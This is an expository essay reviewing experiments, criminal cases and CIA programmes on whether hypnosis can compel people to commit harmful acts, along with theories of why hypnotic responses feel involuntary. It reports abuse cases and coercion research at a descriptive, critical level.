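Nearly everyone who attempted the tasks said afterwards that they had felt safe. Many had found the tasks repugnant but were convinced that responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. They had different explanations for how harm would be prevented. Some thought that someone had removed the snake's fangs or venom. Some doubted that the acid was real, even as they put a hand into it. Others expected Evans to duck or jump into a tub of water, or the glass to be back in place. One person decided that they were seeing only an image of Evans produced by mirrors.

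Orne used the example of a capsule to explain why people in an experiment assume that they are safe. If an experimenter tells a volunteer that a capsule contains a deadly poison but makes it clear that he really wants them to swallow it, the volunteer has to conclude that it isn't poisonous or that an antidote is ready. The more seriously the experimenter insists, the safer the act appears. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants infer what is expected of them. These include the instructions, the experimenter's manner, the setting and rumors about the study.

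These cues strongly influence behavior. Orne gave people pages of random digits and told them to add up the rows, tear each finished page into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. He wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue, but they kept going until the experimenters lost patience. Orne and Holland predict that outside an experiment, a secretary asked to type a letter perfectly, tear it up and type it again would quit after two or three rounds.

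The participants' explanations may not be entirely reliable. Someone who has just thrown acid at a stranger's face has a motive to say that they knew it was safe, and people may also invent a reason for something they did without much thought. The faculty members presumably trusted Orne and Evans not to maim them, yet no amount of persuasion could get them to touch the coin. Orne and Holland attribute this to the lack of an experimental relationship. If they are right, trust alone wasn't enough, and the students complied partly because they had agreed to do as they were told.

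### How much the result proves

Orne and Evans say that their study does not settle whether hypnosis can produce antisocial behavior. It shows that the acts chosen by Rowland and Young could not answer the question. If all six simulators comply, hypnosis cannot raise the rate, so even a very powerful effect would go undetected.

The groups were also tiny, with six people in each. Even if all six hypnotized people had complied, the difference from the simulators would have been significant (at the 5% level on a two-sided test) only if no more than one simulator had complied. Six out of six is also consistent with a true compliance rate as low as 54%. Orne and Evans did no significance tests, and argued that for their purpose it was enough that simulators performed the acts at all. This is a valid criticism of Rowland and Young, but it leaves open whether hypnosis has some smaller effect.

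Simulators and hypnotized people may also behave the same way for different reasons. A simulator, for example, may throw acid to keep up an act. The hypnotized students said they had been more passive under hypnosis than when awake and less concerned about consequences or safeguards. This might be a real effect of hypnosis, but it might also reflect what people expect hypnosis to feel like or result from Orne's more forceful manner that day. Evans also rated them as less disturbed under hypnosis, but he knew who was hypnotized.

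Before the experiment, the best laboratory evidence that hypnosis could do something like override a person's will was that hypnotized people picked up deadly snakes and threw acid. The experiment showed that people who were only pretending to be hypnotized did the same, so anyone using that evidence then had to explain why.

### Milgram and obedience without hypnosis

Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, which he began publishing in 1963, made the same problem famous. Members of the public volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each played the teacher and had to punish another man, the learner, with a stronger electric shock for every mistake. The switches went up in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he complained, then screamed, and eventually refused to answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter calmly told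 him to go on.

Orne (1972) notes in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* that forty psychiatrists guessed about one person in a thousand would give the maximum shock. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* reports that in the baseline version everyone went to at least 300 volts and 65% went to 450. Compliance fell as the victim came closer, from 62.5% when the teacher could hear him to 40% when the two were close together and 30% when the teacher had to hold the victim's hand.

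If Milgram's participants believed they were torturing a stranger, an experimenter can get most people to do that without hypnosis. A hypnotist would then need an extraordinary result to show that hypnosis had added anything. Orne and Holland doubted that the participants believed this. They compared the experiment to a stage magician's guillotine trick, in which the volunteer may laugh nervously but pulls the lever because he knows that nobody will be beheaded. An experimenter who calmly takes notes while a man screams gives a strong hint that the man is all right. On this view, compliance fell when the victim was nearby partly because the acting was more convincing up close.

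Charles Holland tested this in 1967 with his own version of the experiment. When questioned carefully afterwards, three-quarters of the participants said they had not really believed in the shocks. He also told one extra group beforehand that something about the study was "fishy", and another that the shocks were only a tenth as strong as labelled. Both groups obeyed about as much as the others and appeared just as anxious. A second experimenter, who did not know who was in which group, could not tell the groups apart. Visible distress is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks the victim is in pain.

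Milgram thought that people facing an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they attend only to its demands and ignore the victim. Later work challenges this account. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* argues that people follow an authority when they identify with it and believe that it is right, rather than obeying blindly. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) put 40 people through a virtual reality version of Milgram's experiment, in which the learner was a computer character. Participants tried to help him by stressing the correct word when they read out the possible answers, which suggests that they still cared about him.

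Milgram's procedure did not override the participants' will. He lied about the purpose of the study and about the shocks, and 35% of people in the baseline version stopped before the end. The participants' behavior is still frightening if even a minority believed the shocks were real. But a persuader who wanted to exploit it would need authority and a good cover story, rather than a special sequence of words.

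### Flags, Bibles and heroin

One way around the safety problem is to choose acts that are offensive rather than dangerous. No laboratory precaution can make destroying a Bible harmless to someone who thinks it is a sin. In *Testing the Coercive Power of Hypnosis* (1975), usually cited under the name of their colleague E. E. Levitt, Parrish, Duane and colleagues asked highly hypnotizable people and simulators to cut up an American flag and mutilate a Bible. A quarter of the participants refused to do one or the other. The researchers drew no conclusion about the power of hypnosis, but they had found tasks that some people would refuse even in an experiment.

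In further experiments with the same two tasks, 14% of the hypnotizable people and 16% of the simulators refused the flag task, while 33% of the hypnotizable people and 20% of the simulators refused the Bible task. If hypnosis overrode people's objections, the hypnotized people should have refused less often, but they refused the Bible task more often. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is better evidence against a strong coercive effect than the Sydney result, because some simulators refused. But most people in both groups complied, so the test could only detect an effect on the reluctant minority. Some of those who complied may also have cared little about flags or Bibles.

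In the early 1970s W. C. Coe and colleagues staged a sale of heroin and asked people to take part in it. Other experiments of the period, listed by Heap (2025) in *Hypnosis and Will*, asked people to steal, make slanderous statements or make homosexual advances. Many hypnotized people complied, but people pretending to be hypnotized were equally likely to. Heap, a psychologist who has long worked on hypnosis, does not think these were very good experiments, perhaps partly because the ethics were so awkward. He concludes that there is no convincing evidence that hypnotized people obey more than others under the same pressure.

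The most striking result on the other side comes from a study of one man, an attorney interested in the legal implications of hypnosis. The American psychologist Milton Kline recruited him and had him expose himself in what seemed to be a public place, though the police had secretly helped to keep the public away. Five hypnotists took part. One could not get him to do it and withdrew, partly because of strong feelings about the experiment. Of the other four, only the one who already had a relationship with the attorney succeeded by suggesting the act directly.

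Orne took this case seriously because an attorney has a lot to lose from an arrest for indecent exposure. But nobody tested whether the same hypnotist could have persuaded the attorney without hypnosis, and the attorney knew he had volunteered for an experiment. He was not particularly upset when Kline lifted his amnesia about six months later. The differences between the hypnotists suggest that the relationship mattered, but with only one participant, the effect of the hypnotist's identity can't be separated from that of his wording or manner.

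A more recent experiment also points to social influence. In *Oxytocin Enhances Social Persuasion during Hypnosis*, Bryant and Hung (2013) gave 28 highly hypnotizable people either oxytocin, a hormone that can increase trust, or a placebo. They then hypnotized all the participants and suggested that they swear, sing out loud and dance at a cue. Those given oxytocin were significantly more likely to swear and dance. They may have trusted the hypnotist more, felt less embarrassed or become more sensitive to what the experimenters expected. Since everyone was hypnotized, the study can't show how much hypnosis contributed, and dancing in a laboratory is much less serious than harming someone. It does show that hypnotizability alone doesn't determine whether hypnotized people comply.

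### Theories that survive every result

Better experiments would not have settled the argument between Wells and Erickson, because each could explain any result. Erickson held that people who do something terrible under hypnosis already wanted to do it, and that hypnosis only gave them the opportunity. The Sydney results fit both views equally well. Wells could say that the woman who panicked at the lizard was not hypnotized deeply enough, and Erickson could say that the other five already wanted to throw acid at someone. Heap still meets hypnotists who dismiss negative results by saying that the researchers were not competent enough.

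Orne's remedy was to check first that the person refuses the act while awake, and in 1962 he designed a full experiment around this check. One experimenter would urge each participant to do various unacceptable things, then select four that the participant refused to do and two that they did. A second experimenter, who believed that hypnosis was irresistible, would then try to make the participant do all six under hypnosis. A third, who believed that ordinary persuasion could achieve just as much, would try to do the same without hypnosis. Half the participants would meet the hypnotist first, and half would meet the persuader first. The two experimenters would hold opposite beliefs so that neither made a half-hearted attempt.

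Orne saw a problem with his own design. A volunteer asked to smash a priceless vase may at first believe that it is priceless, but by the third request they will probably suspect that it is not. They may also work out that the researchers expect them to give in under hypnosis. Simulators would reveal whether this was happening, because they would pick up the same expectation without being hypnotized.

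He therefore also proposed a test that participants would not recognize as one. A graduate student would run an apparently ordinary study of hypnosis and perception over several sessions. After the second, the student would find a pretext to invite the participant to his home in the evening. There he would hypnotize them and tell them to steal a copy of his own doctoral examination from the department chairman's office, then forget that he had asked. The student would plainly gain from the theft, so the participant would have no reason to think it was part of the research.

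This experiment would also need simulators. If they stole the exam as often as the hypnotized people, the result would not show that hypnosis caused the thefts. But if nearly all the simulators refused or reported the student to the senior researcher, and some of the hypnotized people brought the student the exam, that would be strong evidence that hypnosis can make people do things they would otherwise refuse to do. It would still not show that hypnosis can reliably override people's will, since the participants would all be unusually hypnotizable and might not be firmly opposed to cheating. Orne thought the ethical limits on research made a rigorous test unlikely.

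Ten years later, in 1972, Orne was more confident. He wrote that the popular belief in a unique hypnotic power to compel repugnant acts "must be rejected". He allowed that hypnosis could make some acts easier, partly by giving people an excuse, as a few drinks or a group of friends can, but he thought it was probably less effective than pressure from friends. Yet in the same article he wrote that testing for antisocial behavior is "all but meaningless" when participants recognize the setting as an experiment.

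If laboratory tests are that uninformative, they can't firmly establish whether hypnosis can compel people to commit harmful acts. Orne's confidence that it can't rested partly on his reading of criminal cases, in which he found other influences strong enough to explain what happened, and partly on his view that believers in a special power had to prove it. He concluded that hypnosis cannot compel people to do what they would not "ordinarily" do, but he counted as ordinary whatever they might do under everyday social pressure. That makes his conclusion more modest than it sounds, since Milgram's experiments showed how much people will do under such pressure. Testing it requires putting the same pressure on people with and without hypnosis, using acts that most people refuse and a setting that they believe is real.

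## Hypnotic influence outside the laboratory

A client alone with a dishonest hypnotist can't count on the safeguards of a laboratory, and someone who acts on a suggestion a day later has no hypnotist present to please. Researchers can study delayed suggestions using harmless acts, but the evidence on hypnotists with bad intentions comes from court cases, therapists' reports and intelligence agency files, none of which properly compare hypnotized people with people who weren't hypnotized.

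### When the hypnotist is out of sight

In 1954 the psychologist Seymour Fisher told 13 hypnotized people that they would scratch their right ear every time they heard the word "psychology". After the hypnosis ended, he tested each of them and they scratched. Then an associate came in and joined Fisher and the subject in an informal chat in which the word came up in passing. Nine of the 13 stopped responding. Seven of those nine started again when Fisher hinted that the experiment had resumed. They seemed to respond only while they thought the hypnotist expected them to.

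Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, pointed out that Fisher's suggestion was ambiguous. Participants could reasonably have taken him to mean that they should scratch whenever they heard the word "psychology" only until the experiment ended, since no experimenter would want them to do it for life. Orne and his colleagues therefore told 17 excellent hypnotic subjects that for the next 48 hours their right hand would rise to touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". Everyone was due back for another session the next day, so the hypnotist had a plausible reason for the suggestion. Another 14 people, who did not respond to hypnosis, took part as simulators.

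The key test took place in the waiting room, where the secretary who handled appointments and payments used the word twice as each person was leaving and once when they came back the next day. Five of the 17 hypnotized people touched their foreheads on both days, and none of the 14 simulators did.

The simulators did try to fool the hypnotist. Sheehan and Orne (1968), in *Some comments on the nature of posthypnotic behavior*, reported that 92% of them responded when he casually used the word in the corridor a few moments after the secretary's last test, compared with 59% of the hypnotized people. Some simulators also told him falsely that they had been responding away from the laboratory. They were better than the hypnotized people at noticing when he was testing them, but they mostly stopped responding when they thought he would never find out, while some of the hypnotized people kept responding.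 This counts against the theory that hypnotized people are only playacting for the hypnotist.

The result is fragile, though. Three simulators responded to the secretary on the first day, two of them because they suspected someone might be watching. Overall, eight of the 17 hypnotized participants and three of the 14 simulators responded to her at least once, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The secretary was also the only observer, and she knew which group some of the participants belonged to.

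Even the five consistent responders all failed to respond when the hypnotist said the word just before cancelling the suggestion, apparently because they could tell what he was about to do. Another participant noticed that they smoothed their hair whenever they heard a certain word, and began listening for it and trying to hold back, "which was a challenge". Sheehan and Orne report that people who became aware of the response often managed to suppress it. Robbing a bank would be much harder to do without noticing than touching one's forehead.

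### Postcards and pills

In *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting* (1998), Amanda Barnier and Kevin McConkey gave highly hypnotizable people a stack of postcards and a posthypnotic suggestion to mail one back every day, a task that nobody could do absentmindedly. In the first of two experiments, they simply asked other highly hypnotizable people to do the same, and this group sent more postcards than the group given the suggestion. In the second, hypnotized people sent more postcards than people told to fake hypnosis, but no more than people who were simply asked.

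Barnier described the studies in Cosmic Pancakes' *Amanda Barnier Interview*. Each stack held 150 cards, and some of the hypnotized people kept mailing them for three months. They went out in the rain to do it, felt they couldn't help themselves, and were annoyed with her afterwards for making them do it. Those she had merely asked, explaining that she was a PhD student who needed help, kept going just as long and said they did it because they had promised.

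The hypnotized people kept making trips to the mailbox for three months and felt compelled to do so, but an ordinary promise was just as effective. Without that comparison, their persistence would have looked like strong evidence of hypnotic power. The suggestion seems to have changed how they explained their behavior to themselves without making them any more persistent. They weren't just pretending, since they outdid the simulators.

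Barnier and McConkey may have used the wrong kind of suggestion. Theirs stated that people would mail the cards, but people often fail at daily tasks because they forget. In *The Effect of Posthypnotic Suggestion, Hypnotic Suggestibility, and Goal Intentions on Adherence*, Carvalho, Mazzoni and colleagues (2008) instead suggested that the thought of the task would come to mind at the right moment. They asked 68 highly suggestible students in Rome to take one placebo pill a day for three weeks. Only 11% of those who were simply asked took all 21 pills, compared with 80% of those who also received the suggestion. The gap in total pills taken was much smaller, because even the first group took about 90% of theirs, and anyone could have thrown the leftovers away. When students were asked to choose a time and place for taking the pill, without hypnosis, 67% took all 21, which was not significantly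 different from the result with the suggestion.

The benefit was less consistent when the task was harder. In a second experiment, 124 American students were supposed to run in place for five minutes a day and report by email. The suggestion made no difference overall, but it helped the most suggestible students and hindered the least suggestible, who may have wanted to show that hypnosis didn't work on them. Carvalho, Mazzoni and Kirsch then ran a larger study, *The Effect of Posthypnotic Suggestion and Task Difficulty on Adherence*, with 323 students in Lisbon, who reported by text message on either their exercise or their mood. Over three weeks, those given the suggestion sent an average of 12.5 messages and the others sent 14.7. Suggestibility made no significant difference this time. Many people in Portugal believe that hypnosis is irresistible, so the researchers wondered whether some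 participants had resisted to test it.

In these studies, posthypnotic suggestion looks like a poor way to control people at a distance. Politely asking someone to do a tedious job every day would work about as well. However, all the participants had agreed to the task, and none of the researchers tested whether a suggestion could get someone to do something they opposed once the hypnotist had gone.

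### Robbery, a gunshot and false confessions

In the most famous criminal case, Palle Hardrup tried to rob a bank in Copenhagen on March 29, 1951, and shot dead a cashier and the branch manager. He escaped on a bicycle belonging to Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, whom he had met in prison. Investigators came to believe that Nielsen had hypnotized Hardrup and directed the crime. The psychiatrist Paul Reiter, who examined Hardrup, published a book about the case in 1958. Orne called it the one documented case of an actual bank robbery following a posthypnotic suggestion.

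Accounts of the verdict differ. Orne wrote that the court wisely declined to decide whether hypnosis had caused the crime, convicted Nielsen as an accomplice and treated Hardrup as mentally deranged. Nielsen later complained about his trial to the European human rights authorities, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers recorded that he had received a life sentence for planning and instigating this robbery attempt and an earlier robbery "by various means including hypnosis". The Danish Supreme Court upheld the judgment. These accounts may be less contradictory than they seem, because a court can find that Nielsen used hypnosis as one of his methods without finding that Hardrup would otherwise have refused.

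It is very hard to tell what hypnosis contributed. The two men had formed an intense relationship over years, partly in prison, where Hardrup had few other people to turn to. Hardrup had a system of delusions, which Nielsen could exploit. After his arrest for a double murder, Hardrup had an obvious reason to say that someone else had controlled him. Any of these could account for much of what happened, and nobody knows how strongly he objected to robbing banks in the first place.

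Deshere's *Hypnosis in Interrogation*, an article that the CIA released in 1993, retells a stranger case from Germany, reported by a doctor named Kroener. A sensitive young schoolteacher fell under the influence of a neighbor, who began with ordinary hospitality and then used hypnosis to get small loans and gifts. To test his power, the neighbor gave the teacher a posthypnotic suggestion to shoot himself in the left hand. The teacher shot himself in the left elbow and thought it was an accident. Finally, the neighbor had him confess to crimes that the neighbor had committed, and a court convicted the teacher based on his confession. The affair lasted five years. After many appeals, Kroener hypnotized the teacher and recovered his memories of the sessions with the neighbor.

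If this happened as described, it is about as close to an override as any case on record, since the teacher had little to gain from being shot or convicted. But the account relies on memories recovered under hypnosis, and Deshere warns in the same article that hypnotized people can lie or confuse fantasy with reality. The teacher did have a gunshot wound and a criminal conviction, but neither shows what the neighbor said to him. Deshere also notes that the teacher had come to do whatever his neighbor asked, so hypnosis is hardly needed to explain his behavior.

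Orne found no case in the legal record in which hypnosis produced antisocial or destructive acts without a long and intense relationship that could explain them by itself. This is a good reason not to fear hypnosis by a stranger, but it is less reassuring about someone who has years to influence a person, because hypnosis may help to build the relationship. Orne accepted that agreeing to be hypnotized might eventually bring the subject closer to the hypnotist and make the subject more willing to do what the hypnotist asks.

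### Abuse by therapists and other trusted people

Orne left alleged sexual assaults out of his generalization because he considered it difficult or impossible to establish what hypnosis had contributed to them. This is a large omission, since sexual offenses, according to Deshere, made up most of the cases of supposed hypnotic crime recorded before 1900.

Milton Kline, who ran the experiment with the attorney, also described three hypnotists who had come to him for therapy and told him how they had misused hypnosis. One, a physician, said he had used it to seduce female patients. A student said he had used it to sexually abuse young children. Another physician had ordered a patient not to eat between meals. When she disobeyed, he angrily suggested that if she ignored his commands again, she would kill her pet dog. She ate between meals again, killed the dog and had a psychotic episode.

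Orne replied that all of this could be explained without hypnosis. Patients often develop intense feelings for their therapists, and some therapists exploit those feelings. The dog's owner was dealing with a furious doctor who might refuse to see her again, and she might have done the same even if he had never heard of hypnosis. His explanation is possible, but it is a guess, as is the claim that the suggestion made her do it. The story also comes from a man who enjoyed his power over patients and had a motive to exaggerate it.

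Orne was less fair to the victims. He stressed that some patients are eager for sex with their therapist, and suggested that alleged victims might use hypnosis as an excuse for something they wanted anyway. He offered no evidence that this was common. A child can't consent to sex with an adult, and a patient whose doctor exploits her trust has been abused whether or not hypnosis contributed.

The dispute came up again in an Australian prosecution, which the psychologist Campbell Perry analyzed in 1979. Female clients had accused a lay hypnotist of sexual offenses, and the court had to consider whether hypnosis could have coerced them. People who report such assaults may say that they knew what was happening but felt unable to move or object. Skeptics about hypnosis have no reason to disbelieve them. The postcard senders also felt compelled, and they had nothing to hide. Someone who believes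 that resistance is impossible may not attempt it, which can give an abuser nearly as much power as if the belief were true. Fear can also stop people from resisting an assault when hypnosis isn't involved.

A better-documented case ended in 2016, when Michael Fine, an Ohio divorce lawyer, was sentenced to 12 years in prison. One of his clients had gone to the police after noticing gaps in her memory of their meetings and finding her clothes out of place. She had recorded him, and the police then recorded another meeting, in which he hypnotized her and spoke to her sexually. Other women came forward with similar accounts. Fine pleaded guilty to several counts of kidnapping and one of attempted kidnapping, so no jury had to decide whether the women could have resisted. Ohio's definition of kidnapping also covers restraining someone by deception for a sexual purpose.

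Fine's clients had not agreed to any sexual contact. They trusted him as their lawyer, many were going through a painful divorce or custody dispute, and he presented the hypnosis as a way to relax. Their trust and his deception gave him the opportunity, while hypnosis may have made the women less alert during the meetings and less able to remember them afterwards. The recordings are strong evidence of what he did, but they can't show whether a client who understood what was happening and firmly opposed it would have complied anyway.

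Courts usually don't need to decide whether hypnosis can override the will. Sexual offenses depend largely on whether the victim consented, and a person can fail to consent without resisting. In other crimes, a hypnotist who gets someone to break the law can be convicted as an accomplice. John Watkins, who had conducted the Army experiments on hypnotized soldiers, worried that criminal hypnotists would go free unless experts accepted that hypnosis can induce crime. Orne thought this fear was unfounded because courts could convict hypnotists without settling that question. He was more afraid that courts would start treating hypnotized people as helpless and excuse whatever they did. A conviction, or a ruling that doesn't mention hypnosis, is therefore weak evidence about whether hypnosis can override the will.

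### ARTICHOKE and MKUltra

Intelligence officers had stronger reasons than any criminal to look for a way to override a person's will, and far more money. The CIA began Project ARTICHOKE in 1951 to study interrogation with drugs, hypnosis and other methods. In a January 1952 memo, the agency asked whether it could control a person so completely that he would obey against his will, even if it meant his own death.

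The best-known test took place in February 1954. Morse Allen, a CIA security officer, hypnotized a secretary and told her to wake a colleague who was also under hypnosis. He said that if she failed, she would become so enraged that she would kill the colleague. The secretary had earlier said that she was afraid of guns, but she picked up an unloaded pistol, pointed it at the sleeping woman and pulled the trigger. Afterwards she seemed to remember nothing and denied that she would ever shoot anyone.

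This test has the same problem as Janet's with the rubber dagger, and here the agency's own security department gave the order. Allen also had no simulators to compare the secretary with.

ARTICHOKE teams also tried hypnosis on prisoners. A July 1952 memo reported success in interrogating two suspected Soviet agents, but the interrogators had combined hypnosis with drugs. The memo came from program staff reporting on their own work to a director who wanted results, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't describe hypnosis overriding the prisoners' will.

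MKUltra, which started in 1953, was larger and is now better known for giving people LSD without their knowledge. Eight of its 149 subprojects involved hypnosis. Some of the planned work was fairly mundane, such as testing whether hypnosis helps people memorize complicated texts or changes their responses to a lie detector. Subproject 84 funded Martin Orne, whose skeptical conclusions carry much weight in this debate. The CIA gave him no particular instructions, and he kept the money in reserve while he waited for other grants. When the subproject ended, he was allowed to keep the unspent part, nearly two-thirds of the total.

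Orne's funding is relevant because the CIA might have wanted its rivals to believe that hypnosis was useless. But his argument from comparing hypnotized people with people pretending to be hypnotized doesn't depend on his honesty about secret work, and Barnier and McConkey's postcard studies later supported his skepticism.

The surviving records describe no reliable method of making people act against their will. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered the MKUltra files destroyed in 1973, and most of what investigators found in 1977 was financial paperwork that had escaped destruction. Records of a successful method could have been destroyed too. But such a method would have been extremely valuable, and the agency would have had good reason to keep using it.

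Deshere's article shows what at least one specialist told intelligence officers. He had searched the literature and asked experts in several countries, and found nobody who admitted to using hypnosis in interrogation. The 1952 memo shows that the CIA had already done so, so he either didn't know about ARTICHOKE or couldn't mention it. His article is therefore useful for its arguments but not as a record of what the agency did.

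Deshere thought an interrogator would have trouble hypnotizing a prisoner at all. In experiments by Wells, Watkins and Brenman, people told to resist hypnosis failed to do so. But the same hypnotist had hypnotized them before, and they may have sensed that the experiment was supposed to show that resistance fails. Deshere also tried to hypnotize four people in their sleep. Three woke up and demanded to know what was going on, and the fourth slept through it. A prisoner who did enter hypnosis could still lie. Watkins had once got a hypnotized member of the Women's Army Corps to reveal information classified as secret, after she had told him she wouldn't. But he was an Army officer, so telling him could do no serious damage.

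Deshere himself proposed faking hypnosis. He reasoned that prisoners who resist interrogation are partly trying to avoid the guilt of helping the enemy while still in control of themselves. An interrogator could spread rumors that he had semi-magical ways of extracting information, have cooperative prisoners confirm that nobody could hold out, and then stage a "trance". A prisoner who believed he had lost control would no longer have to blame himself for talking.

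## Whether hypnosis removes control or only the feeling of control

Deshere's fake trance depended on prisoners wrongly believing they had lost control. People who really respond to hypnosis may be making a similar mistake. They often describe what they did as something that happened to them, and many outsiders take this literally. *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion* (Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of students from several countries in which 49% were wary of hypnosis because they thought it meant giving up their free will to the hypnotist.

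A person who says "I didn't raise my arm" during hypnosis may be right. They may also have raised it without noticing that they meant to, or they may be telling the hypnotist what they think a hypnotized person should say. Hypnosis has taken away control only if they are right.

### Measuring the feeling

Researchers usually ask people to rate how involuntary each response felt. Kevin McConkey and his colleagues also had people use a dial to show, from moment to moment, how strong or real an effect seemed. According to Barnier, Dienes and Mitchell in *How Hypnosis Happens*, this work showed that people can work quite actively on an effect while the hypnotist is suggesting it and still find it involuntary when tested. Of two excellent subjects McConkey studied closely, one listened and waited for things to happen, while the other decided how to produce them.

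Ratings are vulnerable to demand characteristics, where people give the answer they think the experimenter wants, since the hypnotist has just told them that the arm will rise by itself. Timing tasks make the wanted answer less obvious. In one, people watch a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, move whenever they like, and report where the spot was when they felt the urge to move. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019) describes a study in which the least hypnotizable people reported the earliest times and the most hypnotizable the latest. On average, the highly hypnotizable group placed the urge after the movement. An intention can't come after the movement it causes, so these people were apparently slow to become aware of theirs.

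Another task relies on an illusion in which a movement and the tone it sets off seem closer together in time than they are. The illusion is weaker when something else moves the person's finger. Lush and his colleagues gave highly hypnotizable people a posthypnotic suggestion that their movements would feel involuntary, and the illusion weakened. It did not weaken in moderately hypnotizable people, who reported no such feeling. Few participants would know how to fake this result, so it is good evidence that the feeling is genuine. It doesn't show that the movement was involuntary, because someone who moved deliberately but had less access to their own intention would give the same result. Lush and Dienes prefer that explanation, though a real loss of control would presumably weaken the illusion too.

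### How the feeling might arise

Researchers still don't agree on how hypnotic suggestions work, as *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* acknowledges before proposing another theory. In most of the main theories, though, the person stays in control. Theorists have mostly tried to explain why responses feel involuntary, so what their theories imply about resisting a suggestion is partly inference.

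Ernest Hilgard, a psychologist at Stanford, described the mind as a hierarchy of control systems under a central executive that directs and monitors behavior. He proposed that in hypnosis a barrier of amnesia separates the directing from the monitoring. When a hypnotized person is told that their arm will rise, the executive still directs the movement, but the monitoring part has no record of this, so the arm seems to rise by itself. On this account, control works as usual, so a person who decides not to respond should be able to stop, provided they notice in time that they are responding.

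Erik Woody and Kenneth Bowers proposed that hypnosis causes a real loss of control. Their theory of dissociated control distinguishes habits, which familiar cues can trigger, from a supervisory system in the frontal lobes that deals with new tasks and holds habits back. Hypnosis weakens the supervisory system, they argued, so the hypnotist's words trigger movements more directly. Resisting should be hard because it depends on the same system. But the loss of control would mainly affect well-practiced acts such as lifting an arm, so it would be of limited use for making someone commit murder.

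The theory also doesn't easily explain how people follow suggestions that take effort. A person given the suggestion that they have forgotten the number four may count their fingers "1, 2, 3, 5, 6". This requires suppressing a very strong habit, which should be difficult with a weakened supervisory system. In another experiment described by Barnier and colleagues, highly hypnotizable people learned words in three categories and, when told to, forgot one word from each category while recalling the rest. Lush and Dienes conclude that dissociated control conflicts with a large body of evidence.

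Sociocognitive theorists think they can explain hypnosis without a special mechanism. Theodore Sarbin compared the hypnotized person to someone playing a role. Nicholas Spanos argued that people try to respond well, for example by imagining something that would lift the arm, and regard the result as involuntary because the situation encourages them to. Irving Kirsch emphasized expectation. He and Steven Lynn later argued that all actions start automatically once a person is ready to perform them, and that the sense of having willed them comes afterwards. If these theorists are right, people's success at resisting suggestions should depend heavily on what they believe hypnotized people can do. But expectation can't be the whole explanation, because when researchers measured people's expectations repeatedly during a hypnotizability test, much of the variation in their responses remained unexplained.

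Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner's cold control theory separates having an intention from being aware of it. Ordinarily, someone who raises an arm both intends to raise it and thinks "I am raising my arm". According to Dienes and Perner, a hypnotized person still has the intention, but the thought is missing or false. If the hypnotist says that a person's arm is stiff and the person strains to bend it, they are therefore keeping it stiff on purpose without knowing it, and could bend it by giving up that intention.

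Cold control theory makes the risky prediction that nobody can do anything under hypnosis that they couldn't also do deliberately. It explains less about why people form the hidden intention. In a laboratory, they probably form it because they volunteered for hypnosis and want it to work. Someone firmly opposed to an act would not have that reason to intend it.

Some recent accounts assume that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and tries to reduce any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by moving the body to make it come true. A suggestion such as "your hand is becoming numb" would supply a prediction strong enough to outweigh the signals from the hand. *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* applies this idea to pain, and adds that patients tend to trust the suggested state more when it seems to arise by itself. If the same process governs movement,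 a person resisting a suggestion would have a plan that conflicts with the suggested prediction, and they would sometimes fail to carry it out. But a suggestion from someone they distrust should have little effect. The key mechanisms still lack direct tests.

### Attempts to resist

P. C. Young, who later did the experiments with snakes and acid, studied whether people could resist hypnotic suggestions in the 1920s. Before hypnotizing people, he asked each to choose one suggestion from his list and try to resist it. They succeeded, but Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and got the opposite result. In 1951 Watkins reported that one woman could not resist even when offered money. Orne thought the hypnotists' attitudes and other demand characteristics probably explained the different results. Wells's subjects, for example, may have sensed his conviction that they had to obey.

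Spanos and his colleagues later tested this explanation by asking highly hypnotizable people to resist suggestions, after telling some that deeply hypnotized people can do this and others that they can't. Those told that resistance was possible were much better at it. Lynn, Rhue and Weekes (1990) reviewed such work in *Hypnotic Involuntariness: A Social Cognitive Analysis* and concluded that hypnotizable people can resist when they see resisting as part of being a good subject.

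If a little information was enough to let people resist, hypnosis had not taken away their ability to resist. It is less clear why the others gave in. Spanos thought they were trying to seem deeply hypnotized, but some may have sincerely believed they couldn't resist and made little effort.

The best sign that suggestion can weakly override people's control comes from *Goal-directed fantasy, hypnotic susceptibility, and expectancies*, in which researchers told people to imagine along with suggestions but resist making the suggested movements. Highly hypnotizable people moved more than the least hypnotizable did, and their responses felt more involuntary. Suggestion may therefore produce some movements that people are trying to prevent. However, someone trying to keep an arm down would not normally imagine it rising, and the participants could presumably have stopped imagining.

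In all these experiments, people tried to resist because the experimenter had asked them to, and giving in had little or no consequence for them. The results therefore don't show that hypnosis would overcome a serious objection, or that everyone could resist a hypnotist they feared or had depended on for years.

### A staged power failure

If hypnotized people keep control, they might be pretending. The secretary's test in the waiting room was some evidence against this, and *The disappearing hypnotist* (Evans and Orne, 1971) reports a more elaborate experiment. A tape recording hypnotized each person and told them that their arm was stuck to the chair until the experimenter released it after the session. It then told them that they were at a concert, tapping a foot to the music. The tape slurred to a halt in mid-sentence and the lights went out. The experimenter, a medical student, muttered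 "the damn fuse" and hurried away. She then watched from the next room through a silk-screen picture that covered a hole in the wall.

Six participants were highly hypnotizable and six were simulators. In an earlier version of the experiment, the ceiling light stayed on and a machine kept humming, and five of the six simulators suspected a trick and faked hypnosis for the full half hour. This time, five of the six simulators opened their eyes within seconds of the door closing. When the power returned after 40 minutes and they heard footsteps, they carefully put their "stuck" arms back in place and resumed tapping.

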